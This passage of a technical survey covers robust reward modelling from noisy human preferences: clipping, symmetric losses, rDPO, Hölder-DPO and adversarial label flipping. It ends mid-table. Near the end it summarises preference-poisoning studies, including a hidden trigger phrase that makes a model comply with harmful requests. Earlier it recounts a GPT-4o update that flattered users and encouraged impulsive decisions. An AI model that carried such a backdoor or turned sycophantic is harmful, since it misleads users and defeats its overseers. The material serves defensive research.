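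Bukharin and colleagues also applied R³M to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained Llama-2 7B on two public datasets of human choices, then used an AI judge to compare its responses to 800 prompts with those of the model before preference training. R³M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Two other methods came within about two points of R³M on dialogue. Filtering out suspicious labels before retraining did slightly better than R³M on summaries but took twice the computation.

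The researchers report sparsity rates of 1.2% for dialogue and 10.8% for summaries, apparently the share of labels with a positive δ, and take this as a sign that the datasets contain noisy preferences. But δ is positive whenever the model gives the recorded choice a probability below 1 − λ, which is 25% when λ = 0.75. People whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model will often make such choices honestly, so the share of positive δs is not an error rate, though a positive δ is a reason to check a label.

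### The misclassification model

The main alternative is the method with a constant mislabelling rate, here written ε. The recorded choice is then A with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(z).

Hung and colleagues, who criticise the method, credit it to a 1988 paper by John Copas. Paul Christiano and colleagues used the same idea in 2017, in the work that brought learning from human comparisons to deep reinforcement learning. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which corresponds to ε = 0.05.

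To see how strongly a label pulls under this model, take the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice and differentiate it with respect to u:

pull = (1 − 2ε) σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) / (ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(u)).

| u | Plain logistic | R³M, λ = 0.5 | Misclassification, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
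| −8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The pull peaks at 0.63 when u is about −1.5, then fades as u falls further, because a flip becomes a better explanation for the label than an unlikely but honest choice. R³M's pull stays at full strength because its penalty keeps growing with the size of the error.

An extended Kalman filter can use this model by replacing p with p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p in the innovation and the noise variance, and multiplying the slope by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05 and a variance of 1 for the reward difference, a label for B lowers z by 0.37 when the prediction is 50%, close to the 0.40 of the Bernoulli update. When the prediction is 99%, the label lowers z by only 0.15, close to the 0.14 of the constant-noise update in PreferenceEKF. The noise variance p̃(1 − p̃) can't fall below ε(1 − ε), or 0.0475, so the filter behaves like one with constant noise when it is confident. In both cases,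 the filter arguably stays close to the better of the two updates.

The model is unbiased if ε is right, but it overstates preferences if raters are more careful than assumed. With ε = 0.05 and no wrong labels, it turns an honest 90% preference into 94%, as clipping at 0.5 does. It turns a 60% preference into only 61%, whereas clipping gives 67%. If people honestly choose A more than 95% of the time, no finite reward difference fits the labels and z keeps rising. Recovery from a confident mistake is also slow, because at u = −5 a correct label has about a ninth of its usual effect.

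Hung and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the flip rate is highest for tied pairs and falls as the reward difference grows. With parameters that give a 10% flip rate for ties, the rate is about 1.2% at z = 6. Choosing between these models requires knowing which comparisons people get wrong.

### Do people mostly err on close comparisons?

Asking the same person twice is one way to test whether labelling errors concentrate on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, some written using personal information and some without it. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". This difference is consistent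 with errors concentrating on close pairs, but with so few repeats it could be due to chance.

The 74% is arguably more important. If clear preferences were stable and errors were independent, about 15% of answers would be wrong, three times the rate usually assumed. But some of the changes were probably moves to a tie, and some people may really have changed their minds.

Evidence from different raters points the other way. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The majority labels of the two groups differed about as often when the models behind the answers were close in quality (48%) as when they were far apart (51%). However, the better model does not always write the better answer, so the gap between two models is a crude measure of the gap between their answers.

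Jha also looked at the 2,885 comparisons where both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. If one answer were always clearly better and labels were flipped independently at a rate of 5%, the figure would be only about 0.6%. But it would be about 9% if every rater, expert or crowdworker, independently chose the better answer 82% of the time. Data of this kind are therefore not enough to distinguish mistakes from the ordinary randomness of the Bradley–Terry model.

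In some tasks, wrong labels are the majority. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels for a simulated robotic hand with the task's true reward. The labels contradicted it in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. Either people could not judge these movements or the reward measured something they did not care about. Under either explanation, a method that assumes a few bad labels among many good ones would not help.

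### Disagreement without error

A label can also contradict the model because the person has different tastes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, leaving out cases where nobody had a strong view. They read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. The most common cause was how long an answer should be, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Vague prompts accounted for about a fifth. Errors in the answers, which some raters may miss or consider unimportant, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. More than three quarters of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request.

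If 60% of people prefer the shorter answer, the other 40% have not mislabelled anything. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this split as a small reward difference. But Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual label. A robust update makes this overconfidence worse by giving less weight to labels for the minority's choice.

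Other labels may not express a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated identical or similar material more than once on a scale up to 100. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs in the PRISM dataset and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another saw two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, differing only in wording, and rated one 100 for harm and the other 0.

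Two of their findings conflict with the idea of sparse outliers. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of the similar pairs they had rated, so inconsistency was not confined to a few careless people. It was also directional, because in PluriHarms the less consistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. These are also ratings of single items, and pairwise choices may be more stable.

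### Biases that raters share

Directional errors are more serious when most raters have the same one. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model such a bias as an addition to the reward difference. For an attribute such as length, rater k picks A with probability

σ(z + θₖ(a − b)),

where a is 1 if A has the attribute and 0 otherwise, b is the same for B, and θₖ is the rater's bias. The error has the same place as in R³M, but it recurs in every comparison where only one answer has the attribute. It is also usually modest. A bias of 1 makes a rater choose the favoured answer 73% of the time when the two are equally good, so no single label looks strange.

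Ferrara and colleagues prove that differences between raters' biases can be identified from labels if enough raters have judged comparisons in common, but the average bias cannot. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer with a given attribute, and subtracting it from every rater's bias towards that attribute, leaves all the label probabilities unchanged. No number of labels can therefore settle whether long answers, for example, are better or everyone is biased towards them. This rules out any purely statistical defence against a shared bias, whether or not it has bounded influence.

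Their own method needs outside information from the user, who names the attribute in advance and decides how often the trained model should show it. The default is how often the model showed it before training. They tested the method on simulated raters with a known bias towards signatures with certain first names. Standard DPO raised the probability of the favoured type from 0.5 to 0.96, and their method removed 81–95% of that shift. On the MultiPref labels, it removed about half of the length that DPO had added.

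Clipping would increase a bias that raters share. A bias of 1 leads 73% of raters to choose the favoured answer from an equally good pair, but a model trained with clipping at 0.5 would predict 82%, equivalent to a bias of 1.49. Once the model has learned the bias, it gives the biased labels a high probability, so only labels from raters who resist the bias produce updates large enough to be clipped.

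There is evidence that reward models amplify such tendencies even without clipping. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how features such as length, structure and jargon affect models that judge answers. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and across all the features they conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn spurious cues such as text format. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier studies found that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people choose.

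### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback probably amplified the problem, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Both describe several changes made at once, so they do not establish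 how much of the effect came from the ratings.

A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up has probably recorded a real reaction, and nothing in this account suggests that the labels were flipped. The problem came from a tendency that many users shared, so a filter that looks for surprising labels can't detect it.

The usual checks did not stop the release either. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process.

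## Which updates still work when a fixed share of labels is flipped?

Random flips pull predictions towards a tie, however much data arrives. If they reverse 10% of the labels, a true preference of 90% appears as 82%, and the plain logistic update converges to a reward difference of 1.52 instead of 2.20. Clipping the innovation at 0.5 gives 2.09, which looks like a repair. But clipping exaggerates preferences whether or not any labels are wrong, and here the two errors happen to nearly cancel. They cancel exactly only at a true preference of 87.5%:

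| True preference | True reward difference | Plain logistic, 10% flips | Clipped at 0.5, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 2.09 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 2.74 |

A recorded share of 82% could also be the true preference with no labels flipped, and the labels for that pair alone can't show which is the case. Any update that is unbiased on clean labels will settle at 82% either way. An update that settles at 90% would overstate the preference if no labels were flipped. Correcting for flips therefore takes extra information, such as a known flip rate or a pattern across many comparisons. One such pattern is that, with 10% of labels flipped, the recorded share never exceeds 90%, even for the most obvious comparisons.

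### When the ranking survives

If fewer than half the labels are flipped, the recorded majority for each pair is still the true majority, so a model that could fit every pair separately would rank every pair correctly. But a reward model gives each output a single score, and flips shrink the score differences unevenly. When 10% of labels are flipped, very small differences shrink by a fifth, and large ones can't exceed 2.20.

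Flipping a fixed share of labels does not change the ranking if people compare every pair equally often. Under the logistic loss, the fitted scores then rank outputs by their total wins, and the flips change each output's expected total by the same linear formula.

Flipped labels can reverse a ranking when comparisons are sparse. Suppose people prefer A to C 99% of the time, B to D 90% of the time, and D to C 90% of the time, and nobody compares A with B. The true scores put A ahead of C by 4.60 and B ahead of C by 4.39, so A is slightly better than B. When 10% of labels are flipped, these leads become 2.11 and 3.03, so B ranks first, and collecting more labels does not correct the order. Clipping at 0.5 gives leads of 2.74 and 4.19, which also puts B first. Language-model comparisons are very sparse because people normally compare only answers to the same prompt.

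### Why convex losses fail

Let u again be the recorded choice's lead in reward, and ℓ(u) the loss. When flips occur at rate ε, the expected loss for a correct label with margin u is

(1 − ε)ℓ(u) + εℓ(−u) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(u) + ε[ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u)].

The first term is the loss on clean labels, scaled down, so all the damage comes from the bracket. For the logistic loss, the bracket grows in proportion to the reward difference once that difference is large, so flips act like a penalty on confident predictions. Clipping at 0.5 halves the rate of growth but doesn't stop it. No curved convex loss can stop it. For any convex loss, the bracket is convex and has the same value at u and −u, so it either stays constant or grows without limit, and it stays constant only if the loss is a straight line.

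The harm the penalty does depends on the model. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) studied a broad class of boosting algorithms, which build a classifier by adding up many simple rules to minimise a convex loss. For any flip rate above zero, they constructed a simple dataset that such a booster learns easily from clean labels but can't classify with better than 50% accuracy when labels are flipped at that rate. Stopping early or limiting the size of the weights does not help.

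This can happen to a reward model. In an invented example, a linear model has two features, and people always prefer the output with more of the first.

- In a quarter of the comparisons, the preferred output is ahead by 50 on the first feature and level on the second.
- In another quarter, it is ahead by 1 on the first and by 5 on the second.
- In the remaining half, it is ahead by 1 on the first and behind by 1 on the second.

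A large enough weight on the first feature classifies every comparison correctly, and logistic training on clean labels finds such a weight. With 10% of labels flipped, the best logistic fit gives the preferred output a probability of 92% in the first group, 73% in the second and 47% in the third, so it gets about half of all comparisons wrong. This happens because only 90% of the first group's labels now favour the preferred output, which limits the weight on the first feature to about 0.05, too small to make much difference in the other groups. The model then relies on the second feature, which helps in the second group but misleads it in the third. With clipping at 0.5, the preferred output's probability in the third group is still only 46%.

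The recorded share is 90% in all three groups, which no pair of weights can predict, though a more flexible model could. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace the failure to linear separators, not to the loss or the algorithm. This is relevant to the filters described earlier, because a filter that updates only the last layer of a network is a linear model on fixed features, and so is more exposed to the problem than a network in which every layer can change.

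### Partial Huberisation

*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) applies this theory to clipping. It shows that, for a linear model updated one example at a time, clipping the gradient is equivalent to changing the loss. If all feature vectors have the same length, the new loss is the Huberised one that clipping the innovation produces. This loss is still convex, so Long and Servedio's construction applies. For any threshold, there is a dataset that a linear model can classify perfectly from clean labels, but on which the model that minimises the Huberised loss does no better than guessing when labels are randomly flipped.

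Their alternative clips the derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted probability instead of the reward difference. For the logistic loss this gives

ℓ(u) = −log σ(u) if σ(u) ≥ 1/τ, and 1 + log τ − τσ(u) otherwise.

Menon and colleagues call this a partially Huberised loss. For a very surprising label, the loss levels off and the pull on the reward difference fades to zero, so the rule is redescending. The bracket ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) is now bounded, and with τ = 2 it stays between 1.39 and 1.69. They prove that, as a result, the best model for clean labels has an expected loss that is never far from the minimum when a fixed share of labels is flipped. This limits the damage but doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

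The method was designed for classification, where only the more probable class matters, and it distorts preference strengths badly. When honest labels favour A, the fitted probability is correct up to odds of τ − 1, but beyond odds of τ the reward difference grows without limit. With τ = 2, an honest preference of 60% becomes 75%, and anything above 67% becomes a certainty. With τ = 10, predictions are exact up to 90%, but the method also fits the shrunken 82% exactly, so it doesn't correct the flips.

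Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, tested this loss on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. With 20% random label errors, it reached 90.9% accuracy, against 86.7% for the ordinary loss. With 50% errors, it reached 74.1%, against 70.9% for the ordinary loss and 84.4% for their own method, which limits the size of the network's outputs.

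### Symmetric losses

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) equals the same constant for every u. Random flips then only scale the expected loss and add a constant, so the best model for flipped labels is also the best for clean ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to preference learning. Its losses include the sigmoid loss, ℓ(u) = σ(−u), and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on either side.

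Under the sigmoid loss, a label for A and a label for B change the reward difference by equal amounts in opposite directions, in proportion to p(1 − p). The difference therefore keeps growing in favour of the majority choice. With enough data, the predicted probability of that choice approaches 1, whether 51% or 99% of labels favour it. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses recover the ranking but not the size of the rewards. They prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained language model to improve on its starting point. This is a weaker guarantee than finding the best model, because reinforcement learning weighs the size of a reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

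The ranking result assumes unlimited data in which every pair has some chance of being compared. In the earlier example with A, B, C and D, a symmetric loss would push all three measured differences towards infinity and leave the order of A and B undetermined.

Nishimori and colleagues also show that unequal error rates reduce to equal ones. A rater may pick the first answer by mistake more often than the second, but swapping the answers swaps the label, so the loss is the same as with a single average error rate. This holds only if an answer's position is unrelated to its content, so it does not cover an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality, although the paper gives this as an example. If people would choose a GPT-4 answer 40% of the time, and this annotator flips 30% of the labels that go against it, the recorded labels will favour it 58% of the time,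 and a symmetric loss will rank it first even though most people prefer the other answer.

The researchers first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, using each digit's value as its true reward. They drew 10,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, flipped some of them and trained for 100 passes. The table shows how often the reward model identified the larger digit in new pairs.

| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
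|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |

Memorisation is a more likely explanation than shrinkage for the logistic loss's nine-point drop at 10% flips. After 100 passes over the same labels, a network can fit many of the wrong ones individually, and the logistic loss produces its largest gradients on those. Shrinkage probably doesn't explain the drop, because a flexible network should still get the directions right.

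In a second test, the flips did much less harm. The researchers trained Llama-3.2 3B for one pass on 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, using DPO with different losses, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained models' answers with reference answers. On Anthropic's HH dataset, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% for standard DPO and from 85.8% to 82.1% for the sigmoid loss. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 60.3% to 55.5% for standard DPO and from 63.3% to 60.7% for the sigmoid loss. About half of the sigmoid loss's lead at 40% was already present with no added flips.

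### Correcting the loss with a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, there is a way to remove the bias without giving up the size of the rewards. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed it for DPO in 2024, under the name Robust DPO (rDPO). It replaces the loss of each label by

[(1 − ε)ℓ(u) − εℓ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals ℓ(u), the loss of the correct label. For the logistic loss, the correction amounts to changing the numbers that stand for the two labels. The innovation becomes

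(y − ε)/(1 − 2ε) − p.

When 10% of labels are flipped, the correction counts a label for A as 1.125 instead of 1, and a label for B as −0.125 instead of 0. A filter can use these values directly, and its estimate for the 90% preference then settles at 90%. The correction also works in the example with two features, because its expected loss equals the logistic loss on clean labels.

This correction is close to the opposite of bounded influence, because it makes each label, including each wrong one, move the model further. At a 40% flip rate, the two labels count as 3 and −2, and the variance of a label's pull is 25 times the usual. The correction relies on many labels cancelling one another out, so it is a poor choice for short streams. As with the misclassification model, if ε is set too high, the strongest preferences grow without limit.

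rDPO's correction for flipped labels has helped little in practice. When Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate of 40%, it won 79.7% of comparisons on HH and 55.2% on UltraFeedback, almost the same as standard DPO. This may be because the correction mainly restores the size of reward differences, which a win rate may not reflect.

### Hölder-DPO

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) derives the influence function for DPO and four variants, including rDPO. A flipped label's influence does not fall to zero under any of the five, even as the model's preference against that label grows without limit. Under DPO it approaches a constant, and rDPO raises that constant, as the label values above suggest. The paper proposes Hölder-DPO, which multiplies each label's gradient by σ(u)^γ, with γ = 2 by default,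 so that the influence of an extremely surprising label vanishes. The proof assumes that the language model's gradients are bounded, which rules out unlimited leverage.

The influence function describes the effect of a tiny share of errors, so this result does not by itself cover a 40% flip rate. For higher error rates, the researchers assume that the correct model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. That holds if every comparison has an obvious answer, but on a tied pair the correct model gives a flipped label a probability of 50%.

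Another reason for its robustness appears in the loss they minimise:

ℓ(u) = −(1 + γ)σ(u)^γ + γσ(u)^(1+γ).

At γ = 1 this loss is the squared error (y − p)² minus a constant. The constant-noise filter is based on the same loss, which random flips bias as usual. At γ = 2, the default for Hölder-DPO, ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) equals −1 for every u, so the loss is symmetric. Like the sigmoid loss, it therefore has an expected optimum that random flips don't change, and it drives every majority preference towards certainty.

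The first experiment used GPT2-large to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped 10–40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward throughout. They also varied γ at 40% flips:

| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were really flipped |
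|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

The low reward at γ = 1 fits the analysis above. In a test on larger models with 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred the Hölder-DPO answers in 63.1% of cases for Ministral-8B and 64.7% for NeMo-12B. Standard DPO reached 58.0% and 60.2%, and rDPO scored slightly lower than standard DPO on both models.

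The method also estimates the flip rate without any clean data. It fits an extra scale factor to the model's probabilities, takes one minus this factor as the share of wrong labels, and flags that share of the labels, starting with the least probable. In the table, the estimate ranges from 24% to 44% depending on γ, although the true rate is always 40%. A user who didn't know the true rate could not tell which estimate to trust.

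On the original HH dataset, the estimate was about 25%. Removing the flagged labels improved all the methods, and standard DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the raw data. But the flagged labels are not necessarily errors. Once the model has become confident about every pair, the formula returns the share of labels that contradict it, so raters who honestly split 75 to 25 on every comparison would also produce an estimate of 25%. Among the removed examples, Fujisawa and colleagues often found prompts that a model should refuse and two answers that both complied, so neither choice was clearly right.

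Hung and colleagues offer a more careful test for single labels. They simulate labels from the fitted model and count how often an honest label would receive a weight as low as the observed one. If this happens less than 1% of the time, the label deserves a closer look. The test doesn't treat an unlikely but honest choice on a close pair as suspicious. It works only if the fitted probabilities are realistic, which rules out models trained with a symmetric loss.

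### How much random noise reward models tolerate

Even the best update loses information when labels are flipped. If the flip rate is known, Fisher information can be used to calculate how many more labels are needed to learn a reward difference to the same precision. With 10% flips, a tied pair needs about 1.6 times as many labels, a 90% preference 2.6 times as many and a 99% preference 15 times as many. With 40% flips, a tied pair needs 25 times as many. Moderate noise therefore adds fairly few labels for close comparisons, and flips mainly destroy information about how strong the clear preferences are.

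In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how random labels affect reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models on HelpSteer2, in which raters use a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and replaced some labels with a random point on that scale. They tested the models on two benchmarks of comparisons with known answers.

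| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The second column follows from the scale, since three of the seven points lie on the opposite side from any clear preference. A "25% noise" result on this scale is therefore comparable to a flip rate of about 11%. The scores fall gradually until the labels contain no information. Small differences between scores are uncertain, because errors that moved labels by only one point gave RewardBench scores from 0.808 to 0.846. The experiment used a loss designed for graded labels, so it doesn't show how the logistic loss or a robust loss would have performed.

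*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a larger study, seems to show even greater tolerance. It used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 comparisons, with the plain logistic loss and a single pass. When 33.6% of the labels differed from the true ranking, the best achievable reward still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as it did with perfect labels. The fit was only slightly looser, with an R² of 0.951 instead of 0.992 for the smallest model.

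But the researchers drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model instead of flipping them at random, so the "wrong" ones fell mostly on close pairs, and the logistic loss already accounts for them. A third of labels can disagree with the true ranking without causing any shrinkage. The study supports ordinary training when people err mainly on close comparisons, but provides little evidence about a constant flip rate.

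These experiments give a reason to prefer one pass over many, since plain training degraded most where the network saw the same flipped labels a hundred times. A streaming method avoids this repetition by default. But the experiments also differ in much else, including the task and the size of the model.

### Running these updates in one pass

All the losses in this section can be used on labels one at a time, because a label's pull on the model depends only on the current prediction and the label. Flagging old labels, however, requires storing the comparisons and scoring them again with a later model.

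The updates differ most in how they recover from a mistake. Suppose the model starts with a reward difference of −5, so it predicts with near certainty that people prefer B, but people actually prefer A 90% of the time and 10% of the labels are flipped. The last column of the table shows approximately how many labels each update needs to raise the difference to zero when its pull is multiplied by a fixed step of 0.1.

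| Update | Settles at, 10% flips | Settles at, no flips | Labels to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss, ε = 0.1 | 90% | no limit | 70 |
| Plain logistic | 82% | 90% | 80 |
| Clipped at 0.5 | 89% | 94% | 130 |
| Misclassification model, ε = 0.1 | 90% | no limit | 330 |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 2 | no limit | no limit | 1,100 |
| Sigmoid loss | no limit | no limit | 2,500 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | no limit | no limit | 30,000 |

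A redescending rule gives almost no weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, which are the correct labels when the model is wrong. With γ = 2, the labels still push weakly in the right direction on average, but larger values of γ can reverse the direction. At γ = 4, if the model's initial probability for A is below 32%, the few labels for B outweigh the 82% of recorded labels that are for A, because the rule gives more weight to labels that agree with the model. As more such labels arrive, the prediction moves towards certainty for B.

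The threshold may also need to change as the model learns. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, found that a clipping threshold suited to one stage of training did not suit another, because the gradients of clean and wrong labels both shift. On CIFAR-10 with five kinds of label error, average accuracy was 60.4% with a fixed threshold and 74.0% with one recomputed at every step. Their method splits the current losses into low and high groups and treats the examples in the high group as mislabelled. It could run on a stream of small batches, but with human preferences the high group would also contain honest minority choices.

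The published tests of Hölder-DPO do not measure recovery from a wrong start. In DPO, the implied reward depends on how far the language model has moved from its reference model, so every reward difference is zero when training begins. Redescending rules respond well to such ties, but a reward model that has been learning from a stream for months has no such neutral starting point.

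## What happens when the wrong labels come from an adversary?

An adversary can do more damage than random flips with the same number of errors, because it can look at a comparison before deciding whether to falsify the label and can make every error favour the same side. In the following invented case, 10% of labels are wrong, either because they were flipped at random or because an adversary flipped only labels that favoured A.

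| True preference for A | Recorded, random flips | Recorded, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 58% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 82% | 80% |

The chosen flips turn a 60% preference into a tie and reverse anything weaker. The adversary can also concentrate its flips on one topic. If that topic supplies a tenth of the stream, flipping every label on it takes the same 10% of labels and turns a 90% preference there into a 10% one.

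Clipping makes the attack on the tied pair worse. With 40% of recorded labels for A, the plain logistic update settles at a reward difference of −0.41. Clipping the innovation at 0.5 exaggerates this false preference, as it does any other, and the update settles at −0.69.

### Small errors that add up

If no label can move an estimate by more than b, k labels can still move it by up to k times b. Errors from honest labellers partly cancel out, so their total effect grows roughly with the square root of k. An adversary's errors don't cancel because they all push the estimate in the same direction.

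Suppose a filter predicts a tie with a variance of 0.1 for the reward difference, and ten false labels for B arrive. With the Bernoulli update, the first label lowers the reward difference by 0.049, and the ten together lower it by 0.40. The innovation never exceeds 0.5 in size, so clipping it at 0.5 would not change any of these updates.

The adversary doesn't need surprising labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that, in a simple form of DPO, flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the model's current parameters. The same holds for a linear reward model, because a flip changes y by 1 and so changes the label's pull, (y − p)g, by exactly g, whatever the prediction was.

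This also gives a lower bound on the number of flips the adversary needs, which Yang and colleagues show is the length of the gradient at its target divided by the largest change that one flip can make to that gradient. Suppose 1,000 people have compared the same two outputs, 600 chose A, and the adversary wants the model to score the two equally. At that target, the labels for A contribute 300 to the gradient and those for B contribute 200 in the opposite direction. Each flip changes the difference by 1, so the adversary needs 100 flips. If 900 people chose A, it needs 400. With ten times as much data, it needs ten times as many flips. High leverage reduces the number, since a flip on a comparison with a feature difference ten times as long can count for ten.

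A filter that forgets old labels loses the protection of a large dataset. If its effective memory is a hundred labels, about ten recent flips can bring a 60% preference to a tie, no matter how long the stream has been running. But the filter also forgets false labels as quickly as true ones.

### Poisoning experiments

In experiments on language models, poisoning a few per cent of the comparisons has been enough to change behaviour. Tim Baumgärtner and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding poisoned comparisons equal to 1–5% of the original dataset made a model mention a chosen entity in a positive or negative light. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning about 0.5% of the data misled the reward model when the trigger was present, but the behaviour survived reinforcement learning only when about 5% was poisoned.

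PoisonBench, a benchmark by Tingchen Fu and colleagues, covers 21 language models. Its results show a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the strength of the poisoning's effect. Larger models were not reliably more resistant.

In all three studies, the attacker controlled some of the text as well as the labels. Yang and colleagues treat adding new comparisons as a separate threat from flipping labels, because an attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the comparisons already in the dataset. Flipping labels is therefore probably less effective per comparison, and the percentages above don't apply to it.

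Users of a deployed model have an intermediate level of access, since they write the prompts but not the answers. Almog Hilel and colleagues found in 2025 that a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers could change what a model told everyone else, for example by inserting fake financial news. Because such a user partly decides what the model learns from, the defence has to limit leverage as well as the effect of a surprising label.

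### Weighting comparisons by uncertainty

Theoretical work on learning under attack usually limits the adversary to a corruption budget C, the largest number of labels it may alter. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that uses a linear reward model and chooses two outputs to compare in each of T rounds. The adversary sees both outputs and the true label, then decides whether to flip the label.

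Their algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), multiplies each label's gradient by the weight

w = min{1, χ/s}.

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward difference under the current model, √(gᵀΣg), and χ is a threshold. The algorithm computes s cautiously, by assuming that every past label carried as little information as the Bradley–Terry model allows. A comparison gets full weight if the reward difference is already fairly certain under the model, and less weight the more uncertain it is.

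This limits an attack because flipping a label changes the innovation by 1, and therefore the weighted gradient by w times g. Measured in the model's own standard deviations, that change is w times s, which is at most χ. Later data only make the standard deviations smaller, so C flips can shift the estimate by at most χC, whichever labels the adversary picks. Di and colleagues add χC to the algorithm's margin of error.

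Huber clipping limits the residual, while this weight limits leverage. An invented example with a clipping threshold of 0.5 and χ = 0.5 shows the difference. Each row describes a label that contradicts the prediction, or either label if the prediction is a tie. The pull is the size of the innovation times s, after clipping or weighting.

| Prediction | s | Plain pull | Huber clipping | Uncertainty weight |
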